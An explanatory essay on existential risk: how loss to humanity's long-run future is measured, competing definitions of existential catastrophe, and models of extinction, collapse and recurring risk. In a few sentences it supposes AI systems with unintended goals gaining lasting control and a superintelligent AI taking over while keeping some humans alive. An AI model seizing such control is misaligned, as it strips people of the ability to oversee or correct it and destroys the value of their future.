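# Threats to the value of the long-run future and how much each could destroy

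## What can be lost and how the loss is measured

Humanity's long-run future could turn out to be worth far less than it might have been, for very different reasons. A war or an engineered disease could kill everyone. AI systems with goals their makers did not intend could gain lasting control. A dictatorship could become permanent, competition could gradually eliminate the things that make life worth living, or a rich and peaceful civilisation could make a serious moral mistake without noticing. Since the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote about such possibilities in 2002, researchers have called the worst of them existential risks, meaning risks of an existential catastrophe. This is roughly an event that destroys a large part of humanity's long-run prospects, whether or not humans die out. Research on these risks draws on moral philosophy, decision theory and some simple models. There is very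 little data, and most of the numbers are guesses or illustrations.

In one possible future, everybody dies this century and nothing of moral worth replaces humanity. Another is close to what *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) calls "common-sense utopia". A hundred billion people are alive at any time, all very happy and free to do almost anything that harms nobody else. War has ended, nature has recovered, and animals suffer little. In this version, the civilisation also never leaves the solar system, although some 20 billion galaxies are within its reach, and it stays the same until it ends.

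A comfortable future involves no disaster if loss is measured in deaths or lost output. But if humanity could have had a future a thousand times better, it has missed nearly all the value available, and the comfortable future is closer in value to extinction than to the best outcome. People dispute whether any future could be a thousand times better. Debating this requires a scale that can measure both the loss from extinction and the loss from falling short of the best outcome.

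### A scale from extinction to the best feasible future

People choose between actions, each of which makes some futures more likely and others less likely. They usually compare actions by expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. If a policy gives a 50% chance of a future worth 0.8, a 30% chance of one worth 0.2 and a 20% chance of one worth nothing, its expected value is 0.40 + 0.06 + 0, or 0.46. This method assumes that expected value is the right guide under risk. Wilkinson, in *The unexpected value of the future*, states that assumption separately from the claims that all lives count impartially and that the value of an outcome is the sum of the value of the lives in it.

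To calculate how much could be lost, Moorhouse and MacAskill value outcomes on a scale with two fixed points. Extinction, which they define as the human population falling to zero with no morally valuable successor replacing it, has the value 0. The best feasible future has the value 1. It is the future at the 99.99th percentile when all possible futures are ranked from worst to best and weighted by well-informed estimates of their probability. Humanity could reach it, but only with extraordinary luck or skill. The achievable value is the difference between the two points.

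Every other future's value comes from comparing it with a gamble that leads either to the best feasible future, worth 1, or to extinction, worth 0. The value is the chance of the best future at which the gamble is exactly as good as having the future being valued for certain. If that chance is 30%, leaving a 70% chance of extinction, the future is worth 0.3, because 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3.

On this scale, valuing the comfortable future at less than 0.5 means preferring a coin toss between the best feasible future and the end of humanity to having the comfortable future for sure. Most people would recoil from that gamble. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that most futures score low, but they concede that this conclusion is not intuitively obvious when value is understood this way. Equal increases are also equally valuable anywhere on the scale. Going from 0.1 to 0.2 is worth as much as going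 from 0.45 to 0.55, even though only the second increase crosses 0.5, the point above which they call a future "mostly great".

The estimated loss depends mostly on the moral view used. In an illustration with made-up figures, Moorhouse and MacAskill score common-sense utopia at 0.0001 on a linear view, where the most value obtainable grows in proportion to the resources used, and at 0.8 on bounded views, where the goodness of the world has a ceiling. Someone who gives equal credence to each of three views, one linear and two bounded, and takes a plain average gets about 0.53. That average assumes that the gap between extinction and the best future is equally important on all three views, which the views themselves don't require.

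Such numbers exist only if a moral view meets four conditions. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern made these conditions standard in the theory of choice under risk, but each has opponents.

Completeness requires that, of any two prospects, one is better or they are equally good. Someone who thinks that a future of great art and a future of great contentment cannot be ranked rejects it. Transitivity requires that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. A common view about population, that adding a happy person makes the world neither better nor worse, conflicts with one or the other. On this view, a world without Ann is neither better nor worse than a world in which she has a decent life, and neither better nor worse than one in which she has a splendid life. Yet the splendid life is plainly better than the decent one. Transitivity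 therefore fails if "neither better nor worse" means equally good, and completeness fails if it means that the worlds are not comparable. The view matters here because one effect of extinction is that an enormous number of people are never added to the world.

Continuity requires that for any prospect ranked between a better one and a worse one, some gamble between those two is exactly as good. Without continuity, there might be no equally good gamble to set a future's numerical value. People who hold that no amount of happiness can justify even a tiny chance of torture reject continuity, since for them no gamble that risks torture can be as good as a middling prospect without that risk.

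Independence requires that mixing the same third prospect into two options, in the same proportion, does not change which one is preferred. People who give extra weight to certainty violate this requirement. Suppose someone prefers the comfortable future for sure to a 90% chance of the best feasible future with extinction otherwise. The comfortable future must then be worth more than 0.9. Now suppose they must choose between a 10% chance of the comfortable future and a 9% chance of the best one, with extinction otherwise in both cases. Many would choose the 9% chance, which implies that the comfortable future is worth less than 0.9, so no single number fits both choices. Someone who is consistently averse to gambling with humanity can still satisfy independence, and simply assigns the comfortable future a higher number.

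Moorhouse and MacAskill consider only views that meet all four conditions, and they acknowledge that some reasonable views do not. The views they consider are open to people other than consequentialists, who judge acts by their results. Someone can value outcomes on this scale and still think it wrong to bring about the best outcome by certain means.

The scale also assumes that the best feasible future is better than extinction. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the philosopher Hilary Greaves collects grounds for doubting that an early end to humanity would be so terrible. She mentions "person-affecting" theories, which tie the value of outcomes to how they affect particular people, theories that put relieving suffering far ahead of promoting happiness, and the harm humans do to other species. Futures worse than extinction can be given negative values, but people who think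 even the best feasible future would be no better than extinction cannot use the scale as it stands.

### Probability times severity

With the scale in place, the cost of a threat comes down to one line:

expected loss = probability × severity

Severity is the fraction of achievable value that humanity loses if the threat occurs. A 1% chance of extinction, which has a severity of 1, has the same expected loss (0.01) as a 10% chance of a threat with a severity of 0.1.

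A certain loss of a modest share of the future's value can outweigh a small chance of losing all of it. *Beyond Existential Risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) illustrates this with a hypothetical case. Small terrorist groups have acquired biological weapons that could kill everyone on Earth, and the risk of extinction from them this century is 1%. A strong world government would eliminate that risk, but it would also entrench more authoritarian control and reduce cultural and moral diversity, lowering the value of civilisation by 5% at every future time. If the future is worth 1 when neither harm occurs, the expected loss is 0.01 without the government and 0.05 with it. If the future would have been worth only 0.4, the losses shrink to 0.004 and 0.02, but the second is still five times the first. Somebody who followed Maxipok, Bostrom's rule of thumb to maximise the probability of avoiding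 existential catastrophe, would nevertheless choose the government. The percentages are invented, and real decisions will seldom be so simple.

The same multiplication explains why small changes in the probability of extinction attract so much attention. Ord observes in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* that the expected value of acting against a near-term danger can grow with the size of humanity's long-run potential.

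The severity of a threat is usually an average over the different ways it could turn out, so it depends on which events are counted. Suppose that a fifth of global dictatorships would last forever and destroy all the future's value, while the rest would collapse and have no lasting effect. Someone who puts the chance of any global dictatorship at 10% should then use a severity of 0.2. Someone who counts only the permanent ones should use a probability of 2% and a severity of 1. Both get an expected loss of 0.02, even though they seem to disagree about probability and severity. An estimate of severity is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which events its author counts as part of the threat.

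Severity also depends on the baseline. If the baseline is the best feasible future, worth 1, then extinction loses 1 and a comfortable future worth 0.3 loses 0.7. But humanity may never have been heading for the best feasible future. If the baseline is instead the expected value of the future today, and that value is 0.2, then extinction loses 0.2 and settling permanently into the comfortable future gains 0.1. Much of the disagreement over how to define an existential catastrophe comes from this choice of baseline.

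### What counts as an existential catastrophe

In his best-known definition, from 2013, Bostrom calls a risk existential if it could bring intelligent life from Earth to an early end, or could destroy most of that life's potential to develop in good ways, with the damage being permanent. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) sets out the four classes into which he sorts such outcomes. The first is extinction. In the second, humanity never reaches technological maturity, because civilisation collapses and does not recover, collapses repeatedly, or levels off. In the third, humanity reaches maturity in an irredeemably flawed form. In the fourth, it reaches maturity but comes to ruin before it has made much of the opportunity. Technological maturity here means the highest feasible level of economic productivity and control over nature, so the comfortable civilisation in the solar system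 belongs to the second class if it has stopped developing short of that level.

An existential catastrophe does not require extinction. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a superintelligent AI that takes over, creates a future of almost no value and keeps some humans alive, much as people conserve giant pandas. They add that extinction is not sufficient either. *Homo sapiens* could disappear because equally intelligent and sentient successors replaced it, and Greaves does not consider that a catastrophe in itself. She would therefore narrow the extinction half of the definition to the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life. Writers on AI still use the broad concept. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment, and allows that humanity could permanently lose its say over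 civilisation while surviving and even prospering.

Bostrom's word "permanent" is hard to apply when humanity might recover. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, describe a totalitarian regime that takes control of the Earth and leaves humanity only a slight chance of ever escaping. People concerned with the long run most want to prevent this kind of event, so a definition of existential catastrophe that excludes it would leave out something important. But if the takeover counts as an existential catastrophe and humanity then escapes, the loss of potential was not permanent. They conclude that potential comes in degrees, and they define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value.

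Suppose the expected value of the future is 0.5 before the takeover, life under the regime is worth nothing, and humanity has a 1% chance of escaping, which would restore the full 0.5. The takeover reduces expected value to 0.005, so it is an existential catastrophe even if humanity later escapes. If escape then becomes impossible, the remaining 0.005 is lost too. Cotton-Barratt and Ord count that as another existential catastrophe, even though the loss is only about a hundredth of the first, because "a large fraction" means a fraction of whatever expected value is left. If humanity does escape, they call that an existential eucatastrophe, an event after which expected value is much higher than before. They think the origin of life was probably one.

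Cotton-Barratt and Ord point out that Bostrom compares humanity with the most optimistic future it could reach, so on his definition failing to achieve something wonderful is already a catastrophe. Suppose, as before, that humanity settles permanently into a comfortable future worth 0.3 when it could have expected only 0.2. This is plausibly an existential catastrophe on Bostrom's definition, because most of the potential is lost, but an improvement on Cotton-Barratt and Ord's, because they compare the outcome with what could have been expected.

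Greaves surveys the remaining choices, beginning with whether to judge an event by what could be expected beforehand or by what actually followed. Suppose you help a stranger across the road. The small delay changes which people are later born, and a century on this leads to a permanent totalitarian takeover. If an existential catastrophe is whatever in fact brings about an enormous loss of value, then helping the stranger was an existential catastrophe. It doesn't count if the definition requires a large drop in expected value, since not helping was just as likely to end in disaster. The reverse is true of the regime from which humanity escapes, which is a catastrophe by its effect on expected value but not by the value finally lost. Greaves finds it a little odd to call helping the stranger a catastrophe, but she sees no harm in it, because nobody would be led to spend resources on preventing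 such things.

Then there is the word "potential", which most authors prefer to "expected value". Greaves considers three readings.

- Potential could be the value of the best future that remains possible. But a dictatorship with a 1% chance of overthrow leaves the best future possible, and so would destroy no potential.
- It could be the expected value of the future if humanity acts as well as it can from now on. That reading assumes away the cases that worry people most, since a permanent dictatorship is a catastrophe precisely because nobody expects humanity to act well under it.
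- It could be expected value, in which case the two kinds of definition are equivalent.

She recommends saying "expected value" and dropping "potential" from the official definition.

Expected value in turn depends on probabilities, and it is not obvious whose probabilities to use. Greaves imagines a dictatorship that AI technology has made permanent. Only its inner circle knows this, and everyone else reasonably hopes for its overthrow until they learn the truth. If we measure how bad an event is by how far expected value falls when we learn that it has happened, the discovery is itself an existential catastrophe. This seems wrong to Greaves, because the discovery only reveals a disaster that had already happened.

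One way out is to use objective chances, as Cotton-Barratt and Ord do. The chance of recovery was already close to zero before anybody found out, so the discovery did not lower it. For this to work, the chances have to be of an everyday kind, like the odds of between one in three and even that President Kennedy gave for all-out nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis. Greaves doubts that there is a tidy way to specify which level of description such chances belong to. She leans towards keeping the probabilities that the available evidence supports, but working out what would follow if the event occurred, holding fixed everything that the event does not cause. Philosophers call this counterfactual imaging. Finding out about a permanent dictatorship does not make it permanent, so the discovery does not count as an existential catastrophe. This method also has a problem. Once people have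 known about a takeover for years, their evidence already includes it, and supposing that it occurred changes nothing. Greaves suggests replying that the takeover *was* an existential catastrophe relative to the evidence people had beforehand.

On a scale where extinction is 0, her test is short. Let E be the expected value of the future and E′ the expected value on the supposition that the event occurs. The event is an existential catastrophe if

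E − E′ > α × E

where α is some large fraction. She would accept 90% or 50%, and the choice matters. An event that takes expected value from 0.5 to 0.2 costs 0.3. That passes the test at 50%, where the threshold is 0.25, and fails at 90%, where it is 0.45.

Greaves's preferred definition also requires the loss to be permanent, which Cotton-Barratt and Ord's does not. She illustrates the difference with a sadist who creates an astronomical number of people this century, tortures them all and dies, after which life returns to normal. If there are enough victims, the loss of expected value matches that of extinction, so this is an existential catastrophe under Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition. Greaves would rather exclude this case and keep the term for losses that last for the whole future, as all the realistic examples do.

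### The objection that these definitions presuppose contested values

*Democratising Risk*, first published in December 2021 by Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who worked at institutes in Oxford and Cambridge devoted to these risks, argues that the standard definitions rest on three moral beliefs: that there is great value in moving beyond the human form, that one ought to maximise total well-being, and that effects on the far future should dominate present decisions. Few people hold all three. In a survey the paper cites, fewer than a quarter of philosophers identified as consequentialists, and only some of those are total utilitarians. Cremer and Kemp grant that an unpopular view can be true, but they argue that a field which speaks for humanity should not rest on an unpopular one.

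If humans lived sustainably and equitably for the next billion years without major technological progress, they would never reach technological maturity. Under Bostrom's classification, this would be an existential catastrophe, just as extinction in a nuclear war next year would be.

The more abstract definitions do not name any such goal, but Cremer and Kemp think they hide the problem. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord counts a permanent return to life without agriculture as an existential catastrophe, and Cremer and Kemp see no reason why someone who cares most about freedom or equality should agree. Ord also proposes that humanity make itself safe before it begins a long collective discussion of what its potential is, and they ask how anyone could identify threats to that potential in the meantime. They also object that nobody has specified how large a loss has to be, or how likely to be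 permanent. They propose separating the ethics of extinction and of different forms of society from the study of what might cause global catastrophes or human extinction. The call for a broader field has since found support in the *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies*, in which researchers who had attended a workshop in May 2023 conceded that the field lacked the diversity of methods and perspectives it needed.

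Greaves does not address Cremer and Kemp by name, but her survey contains the best reply to them. Premature extinction is the only definition on offer that avoids evaluative terms, and it leaves out permanent dictatorship. Someone could add dictatorship to a list in neutral language, but they would choose it because they think it is terrible, so the list would still depend on their values. Neutral language would not remove the disagreement either. People would argue about how bad certain events are instead of whether they are existential catastrophes, and Greaves does not find either argument clearly more useful. Besides, Cotton-Barratt and Ord use "value" to mean whatever we care about, so a person who prizes equality and sustainability can adopt their definition and deny that the billion-year society is a catastrophe.

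This reply defends the abstract definitions better than it defends the people who use them. An author who leaves "value" open and then fills it with their own ideals without saying so is doing what Cremer and Kemp criticize. Authors can avoid this by stating the moral view behind each estimate of severity. The billion-year society might score 0.8 for somebody who thinks value has a low ceiling, but close to zero for somebody who thinks value grows with every galaxy settled.

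The proposed division of labour between estimating probability and judging severity fits the formula for expected loss rather well for extinction. Epidemiologists can estimate the probability that a disease kills everyone without agreeing on how bad that would be, and philosophers can debate the severity without knowing any virology. The division fits much less well for a prosperous civilisation that makes a moral mistake. Nobody can estimate how likely such a mistake is without some view of what would count as one, so contested values affect the probability as well as the severity.

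## Human extinction, collapse and recurring risk

The British philosopher Derek Parfit ended *Reasons and Persons* (1984) by comparing peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He believed the difference between the two wars was very much greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war, though he thought most people would believe the opposite.

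Parfit thought that the difference between a war that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone is greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war. Anyone who counts only the dead will find this hard to accept, because of eight billion people the smaller war kills 7.92 billion and the larger one kills another 80 million. Parfit was thinking of what would come afterwards. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old, the Earth could stay habitable for another billion years or so, and the survivors of the smaller war could rebuild. The larger war would leave nobody to rebuild, and it would also end science, art and moral progress, which matters to people who don't measure value by the sum of happiness. Rendall cites an estimate that extinction would be "something like a million times worse", counting the people who would never live.

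Counting those people also changes which risks look acceptable. Around 2000, physicists defended a new particle collider by arguing that its chance of destroying the Earth was below 2 in 100 million. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) multiplied that upper limit by a world population of six billion and got up to 120 expected deaths. He then supposed that ten billion people would be alive at any time for the next billion years, each living for a century, which makes 10¹⁷ future lives. If those lives count too, the expected loss could be as high as two billion lives. Kent calls his estimate of future lives crude and stresses that the real risk from the collider may be zero. He also concedes that his argument will not persuade anyone who denies that killing everybody is far worse than killing almost everybody.

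### How much the future could hold

Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" (2003) extends the calculation beyond the Earth. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, contains roughly 10¹³ stars. If ten billion people could live around an average star, the supercluster could support 10²³ people at a time. Each century of delay in settling it would then mean about 10²³ fewer lives, or about 10¹⁴ for each second of delay. If computers could run human minds, the loss would rise to about 10³⁸ lives per century.

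Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed, although these numbers seem to make speed the overriding priority. Galaxies last for billions of years, so arriving a few decades late would lose only a tiny fraction of their value, while extinction would lose all of it. He estimated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. Later authors mostly use his phrase for the loss from never expanding, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's topic page *Astronomical waste*.

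These are all estimates of how many people the resources could support, but demographers expect far fewer to exist. Thorstad (2023) points out in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that the average number of children per woman has fallen from more than 5 in 1965 to about 2.3, and that the population shrinks when the rate is below about 2. He reports a projection by the economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which the rate settles at 1.66. On that assumption, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even if no catastrophe occurs. By comparison, MacAskill's illustration, in which humanity stays on Earth at its present size for 500 million years, has 5 × 10¹⁶ people.

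Extinction would still have a severity of 1 in the smaller future, because it would destroy everything that future contained. Less would be at stake, however, compared with other goods, such as the welfare of people alive now. But nobody can be confident about birth rates thousands of years ahead, and a small chance of a very large population dominates the average. A 1% chance of MacAskill's 5 × 10¹⁶ lives adds 5 × 10¹⁴ lives to that average, which is 20,000 times 25 billion. Thorstad accepts that the projections could be wrong, and thinks that minds running on computers could multiply much faster than people, especially if somebody designed them to value expansion.

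### Whether something would replace humanity

Extinction has the value 0 only because its definition excludes any morally valuable successor, so the death of every human would be extinction in this sense only if no such successor followed. MacAskill's essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) estimates that if most other mammals survived, there is a more than 50% chance that another species would develop a technological civilisation in the hundreds of millions of years before the Earth becomes uninhabitable. If no other species did, he puts the chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe at around 50%.

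Both numbers are guesses. If each is exactly 50%, the chance that nobody replaces humanity is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. If the replacements would be as good as humanity's descendants, human extinction has a severity of 0.25, which matches MacAskill's example of a 75% reduction in the value of preventing it. A disaster that killed all life on Earth would leave only the aliens as possible replacements, so its severity would be 0.5.

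More generally,

severity = 1 − p × w

where p is the chance of replacement and w is the value of the replacement's future as a fraction of the value of humanity's. With p at 0.75, a replacement one-fifth as good brings the severity back up to 0.85. A replacement more than a third better than humanity makes it negative, so that saving humanity would do harm. Anyone who wants to prevent extinction for the sake of the long run therefore has to believe that other civilisations would not be much better than ours. It is not enough to believe that human civilisation is better than nothing.

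Three considerations support a severity above 0.25. Technological intelligence has appeared only once in more than 500 million years of animal life, which is some evidence that it seldom evolves. If a delay of ten million years is as bad as at most one percentage point of risk, as Bostrom calculated, then waiting 300 million years for it to evolve again could lose up to 30% of the future's value. And someone who cares about distinctively human goods, such as our kinds of friendship and art, will expect a low w from any other species.

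### Collapse and recovery

Parfit's argument also depends on what happens after the smaller war. A global collapse that leaves survivors has two costs. Humanity may never recover, and if it does, the civilisation it rebuilds may have a worse future than the old one would have had. Let q be the chance of no recovery, and d the fraction of value lost if humanity recovers. Assuming that a humanity which never recovers achieves almost nothing of lasting value,

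severity = q + (1 − q) × d

If q is 5% and d is 10%, the severity of the smaller war is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10, or 0.145. Going from peace to the smaller war then loses 0.145 of the future's value, and going from the smaller war to the larger one loses the other 0.855, about six times as much. Parfit's ranking holds whenever the severity is below 0.5. The second difference would be a million times the first only if the severity were about one in a million, which requires near certainty that the survivors would recover completely.

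No global industrial civilisation has ever collapsed, so estimates of q rely on analogy and on working out what survivors would need. In a 2020 study, Luisa Rodriguez asked whether collapse would lead directly to extinction within about a generation. She judged this exceedingly unlikely if half the population died and buildings, roads and power lines stayed intact. She still thought it very unlikely if 90% died amid heavy damage and a nuclear winter, and fairly unlikely if 99.99% died, leaving some 800,000 people. Survivors could live for a time on stored food and salvaged goods while they learned to produce their own, and extinction would require many separate groups to all fail.

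Humanity could survive a collapse and still fail to recover. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill argues that we would probably recover even from the loss of 99% of the population, because the survivors would inherit tools, crops, books and the knowledge that an industrial society is possible. Farming and cities also arose independently in several parts of the world, from much less promising beginnings. His main worry is that the first industrial revolution ran on easily mined coal, and survivors would find it harder to industrialise again if that coal had already been burned. The historical recoveries he cites, such as the rebuilding of Hiroshima, are weak evidence about a global collapse because they took place with an intact world around them.

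Delay contributes almost nothing to d. If the future could last a billion years, taking 10,000 years to rebuild wastes 0.001% of it. Having to pass through a dangerous period again could add much more. Suppose humanity must survive one more century with a 20% risk of extinction before it reaches lasting safety, and a collapse would force it to survive two such centuries instead. The collapse would cut its chance of reaching safety by a fifth, from 80% to 64%, so d is 0.2 even if recovery is certain.

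With falling birth rates, a population may never make up its losses from a war or famine. A population that tends to grow until it reaches the limit of its resources soon replaces those losses. But if people choose small families whatever their resources, the descendants of the dead are missing from every later generation. Thorstad reports work by Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden in which medium-sized shocks of this kind may prevent between 1% and 10% as many future lives as extinction would. These results come from population models that assume small families remain the norm.

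### Extinction risk that returns every century

Preventing extinction this century does not guarantee the billion years that Parfit and Kent had in mind, because humanity might die out in the next century. David Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* works out the implications, starting with a simple model from Ord. In this model, every century that humanity survives has the same value v, every century carries the same extinction risk r, and nothing after extinction has value.

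Call the expected value of the future V. With probability 1 − r humanity survives this century, which is worth v, and then faces exactly the same prospect again, which is worth V. So

V = (1 − r)(v + V)

and solving for V gives

V = v(1 − r)/r

The future is worth 4v if the risk is 20% per century and 499v if it is 0.2%, where v is the value of one century.

Now suppose that people can cut this century's risk by a fraction f without affecting any later century. The chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. Surviving is worth v + V, which equals v/r. The gain is therefore

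f × r × v/r = f × v

and r has disappeared. A 10% cut in a 20% risk raises the chance of survival by two percentage points and protects a future worth 5v, for a gain of 0.1v. A 10% cut in a 0.2% risk raises it by only 0.02 points but protects a future worth 500v, and the gain is again 0.1v. Even removing this century's risk altogether gains just one v.

In this model, a higher extinction risk doesn't change the value of a proportional cut in the risk, and it lowers the value of a cut of fixed size. Reducing the risk by 0.1 percentage points gains 0.5v if the risk is 0.2% and 0.005v if it is 20%. People usually assume instead that preventing extinction is more urgent when the risk is high. Thorstad directs this argument at writers who believe both that existential risk is very high, at around 20% this century, and that reducing it has astronomical value.

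The same cancellation means that the futures people save are mostly poor ones. Suppose the risk of extinction is the same in every century, and equally likely to be 20% or 0.2%. If humanity survives this century, its future is worth about 250v on average. But a 10% cut in this century's risk is a hundred times more likely to prevent extinction if the risk is 20%, and the future it saves is then worth only 5v. Averaged over the cases in which the cut prevents extinction, the future is worth about 10v. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) draws on Philip Trammell to argue more generally that a world that needs saving is more likely to be badly coordinated or vulnerable, so we should expect less from its future.

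Future centuries may be more valuable than this one because they may contain more people who live longer and better lives. Thorstad calculates the gain from a 10% cut in this century's risk when the value of a century grows in proportion to the number of centuries that have passed (linear growth), to its square (quadratic) or to its cube (cubic).

| Growth in value | Risk of 20% per century | 2% | 0.2% | 0.02% |
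|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| Linear | 0.5v | 5v | 50v | 500v |
| Quadratic | 4.5v | 495v | 49,950v | about 5 million v |
| Cubic | 60.5v | 73,505v | about 75 million v | about 75 billion v |

Growth raises every figure, but it raises those on the right much more, so with growth, pessimism about risk greatly reduces the value of the cut. We would expect cubic growth if humanity spread through space at a constant speed in all directions, filling a sphere. Thorstad doubts that humanity would expand this way, since populations may shrink and the expansion would have to start soon. Still, in his table, a 10% cut under cubic growth is worth 60 present-day centuries even if the risk is 20%, which is a great deal to gain from one century's effort.

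The philosopher Christian Tarsney built a fuller model of such an expansion. He compares spending a million dollars on preventing extinction with spending it on global health, where it would buy 10,000 years of healthy life. In his model, humanity starts settling the stars after a thousand years and moves outwards at a tenth of the speed of light. In Thorstad's version, preventing extinction is the better use of the money if the later risk is below about 1.3% per century. Thorstad then assumes that each new colony needs a thousand years to fill up before it sends out settlers, which slows the expansion twentyfold and lowers the threshold to about 0.15%.

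### Cumulative risk and background risk

Bostrom (2013) argued that even very small reductions in existential risk are enormously valuable. If a billion people live on Earth at any time for another billion years, there will be 10¹⁶ future lives. Reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point (10⁻⁸) would then be worth a hundred million lives.

The multiplication assumes that avoiding extinction secures the whole billion years. Thorstad distinguishes the risk in one period from the cumulative risk over all of them. The chance of surviving ten million centuries with a risk of r in each is (1 − r)^10,000,000. For this chance to reach even 10⁻⁸, r has to be below about two in a million, roughly 100,000 times lower than the 15 to 20% that many of these writers estimate for the present century. The reduction Bostrom presents as tiny could therefore require an extraordinary change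 in every future century, and nobody alive today controls those centuries. If one generation faces a risk of one in ten, 100,000 later generations would have to face no risk to bring the average down to one in a million.

Reducing any one danger also achieves less when others remain. In 2017, Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the benefit of spending $250 billion to reduce the risk of extinction from biological causes by 1%. They assumed that ten billion people would otherwise be alive for the next million years, or 10¹⁶ years of life. In one of their three models, each year of life saved cost between $18 and $50, far less than the tens of thousands of dollars that governments will often pay.

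Thorstad adds the risk of extinction from other causes. If total extinction risk is 20% per century, humanity will probably not last long after being saved from a pandemic, and the cost in the same model rises to between $7,100 and $20,000. This assumes that the spending reduces biological risk in every future century. If it reduces the risk only in this century, the cost is between $35,000 and $100,000, compared with about $100 for the best global health programmes. Lowering the total risk to 1% per century reduces that cost to between $1,800 and $5,000. The comparison depends on Millett and Snyder-Beattie's inputs. In their most pessimistic model, biological extinction is at least a hundred times more likely, and the cost at a total risk of 1% is between $13 and $50, less than for the best global health programmes.

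### Whether the danger will pass

The term r cancelled out because the same risk threatened humanity in this century and in all later ones. If the present danger is temporary, it no longer cancels. Suppose this century's risk is r, and every later century has a much smaller risk s. Surviving this century is then worth v/s, and the gain from cutting its risk by f is

f × r × v/s

With r at 20% and s at 0.2%, cutting r by 10% gains 10v, a hundred times as much as before. In this case, a higher present risk makes the cut more valuable, as people expected. The astronomer Carl Sagan called such a stage the "time of perils", when a civilisation acquires the power to destroy itself and either learns to control that power or perishes.

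If the danger lasts for N centuries, people who survive this one must also survive the other N − 1. That multiplies the gain by (1 − r)^(N − 1), apart from a small extra term of at most f × v. Thorstad calculates the gain from a 10% cut when the risk is 20% in each dangerous century.

| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
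| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3.0v | 0.1v |

If the value of each century doesn't grow and the danger lasts two centuries, the risk would then have to fall to about one in 60,000 per century for the cut to be worth a thousand centuries. If the danger lasts 50 centuries, what happens afterwards hardly matters, because humanity is so unlikely to survive that long. Similarly, someone with a 20% chance of dying on each day of one weekend should do a lot to survive it, but if the same daily risk lasted a year, they would almost certainly die and might as well enjoy the time left.

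The table assumes that risk stays at 20% and then drops suddenly, but a gradual decline can have as large an effect. MacAskill notes in *Better Futures* that something can have a positive chance of lasting forever if the danger to it shrinks fast enough (roughly, faster than 1/t, where t is time). He was discussing how long a political order might last, but the same mathematics applies to a species. If extinction risk is 20% this century, 10% in the next, 5% in the one after and keeps halving each century, humanity has about a 65% chance of never dying out.

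A slower decline, to 20%, then 10%, 6.7%, 5% and so on in proportion to 1/t, makes extinction certain eventually, but humanity would still have about a 5% chance of lasting a million centuries. If humanity could last a billion years at most, a 10% cut in this century's risk would then be worth more than 10,000v. These declines are only illustrations, but they show that the risk can fall gradually, as long as it keeps falling for a very long time.

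Thorstad observes that the pessimists' own reasoning gives grounds to doubt such a decline in risk. They think risk is high because new technology has given people unprecedented destructive power, and future technology will probably be more powerful still. He examines three reasons to expect safety anyway.

Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser. Ord compares it to an adolescent who may still acquire prudence, patience and a sense of unity. Thorstad replies that neither explains why this should happen quickly or how it would reduce risk several thousandfold. For example, several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's population, so a sense of unity would lead their governments to care about at most 20 times as many people. Even if their concern for safety grew in proportion, that would fall far short of what is needed. Thorstad allows that several virtues might reinforce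 each other, but he has not seen anyone work this out in detail.

A more detailed argument comes from economics. As people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose by dying, so they should spend a growing share of their income on safety. In a model that Leopold Aschenbrenner published in 2020, society divides its workers and researchers between producing consumer goods and producing safety. Risk rises with consumption and falls with safety spending. Risk may rise for a time, but it then falls towards zero fast enough to give humanity a real chance of surviving for billions of years, provided that society divides its resources in the best way and consumption does not raise risk much faster than safety spending lowers it. Faster economic growth can then reduce the overall risk, even though it raises risk for a while, because people sooner become rich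 enough to buy safety.

Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, gives some evidence of a shift towards safety: the rising share of research and total spending that goes to health, the growing cost of complying with safety and environmental rules in the United States since 1970, and the increase in research on alternative energy. But health care mostly protects the people who buy it, while preventing extinction protects everyone, including people in other countries and people not yet born, so each country has a reason to leave the expense to others. Thorstad makes this point against the assumption that society will divide its resources well. He adds that the dangers that most worry pessimists come from technology rather than consumption, and that safety research can itself be dangerous. For example, a technology for deflecting asteroids away from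 Earth could also steer them towards it.

Forecasts about engineered diseases give the idea limited support. Clancy treats one forecasting tournament as the best available evidence. Its experts' median forecasts imply that the annual risk of an engineered pandemic killing more than 1% of humanity will be about seven times lower between 2050 and 2100 than between 2030 and 2050. For the generalist forecasters with strong track records, the implied risk hardly falls. Even a sevenfold fall is far smaller than the reductions in Thorstad's table, which begin at twentyfold.

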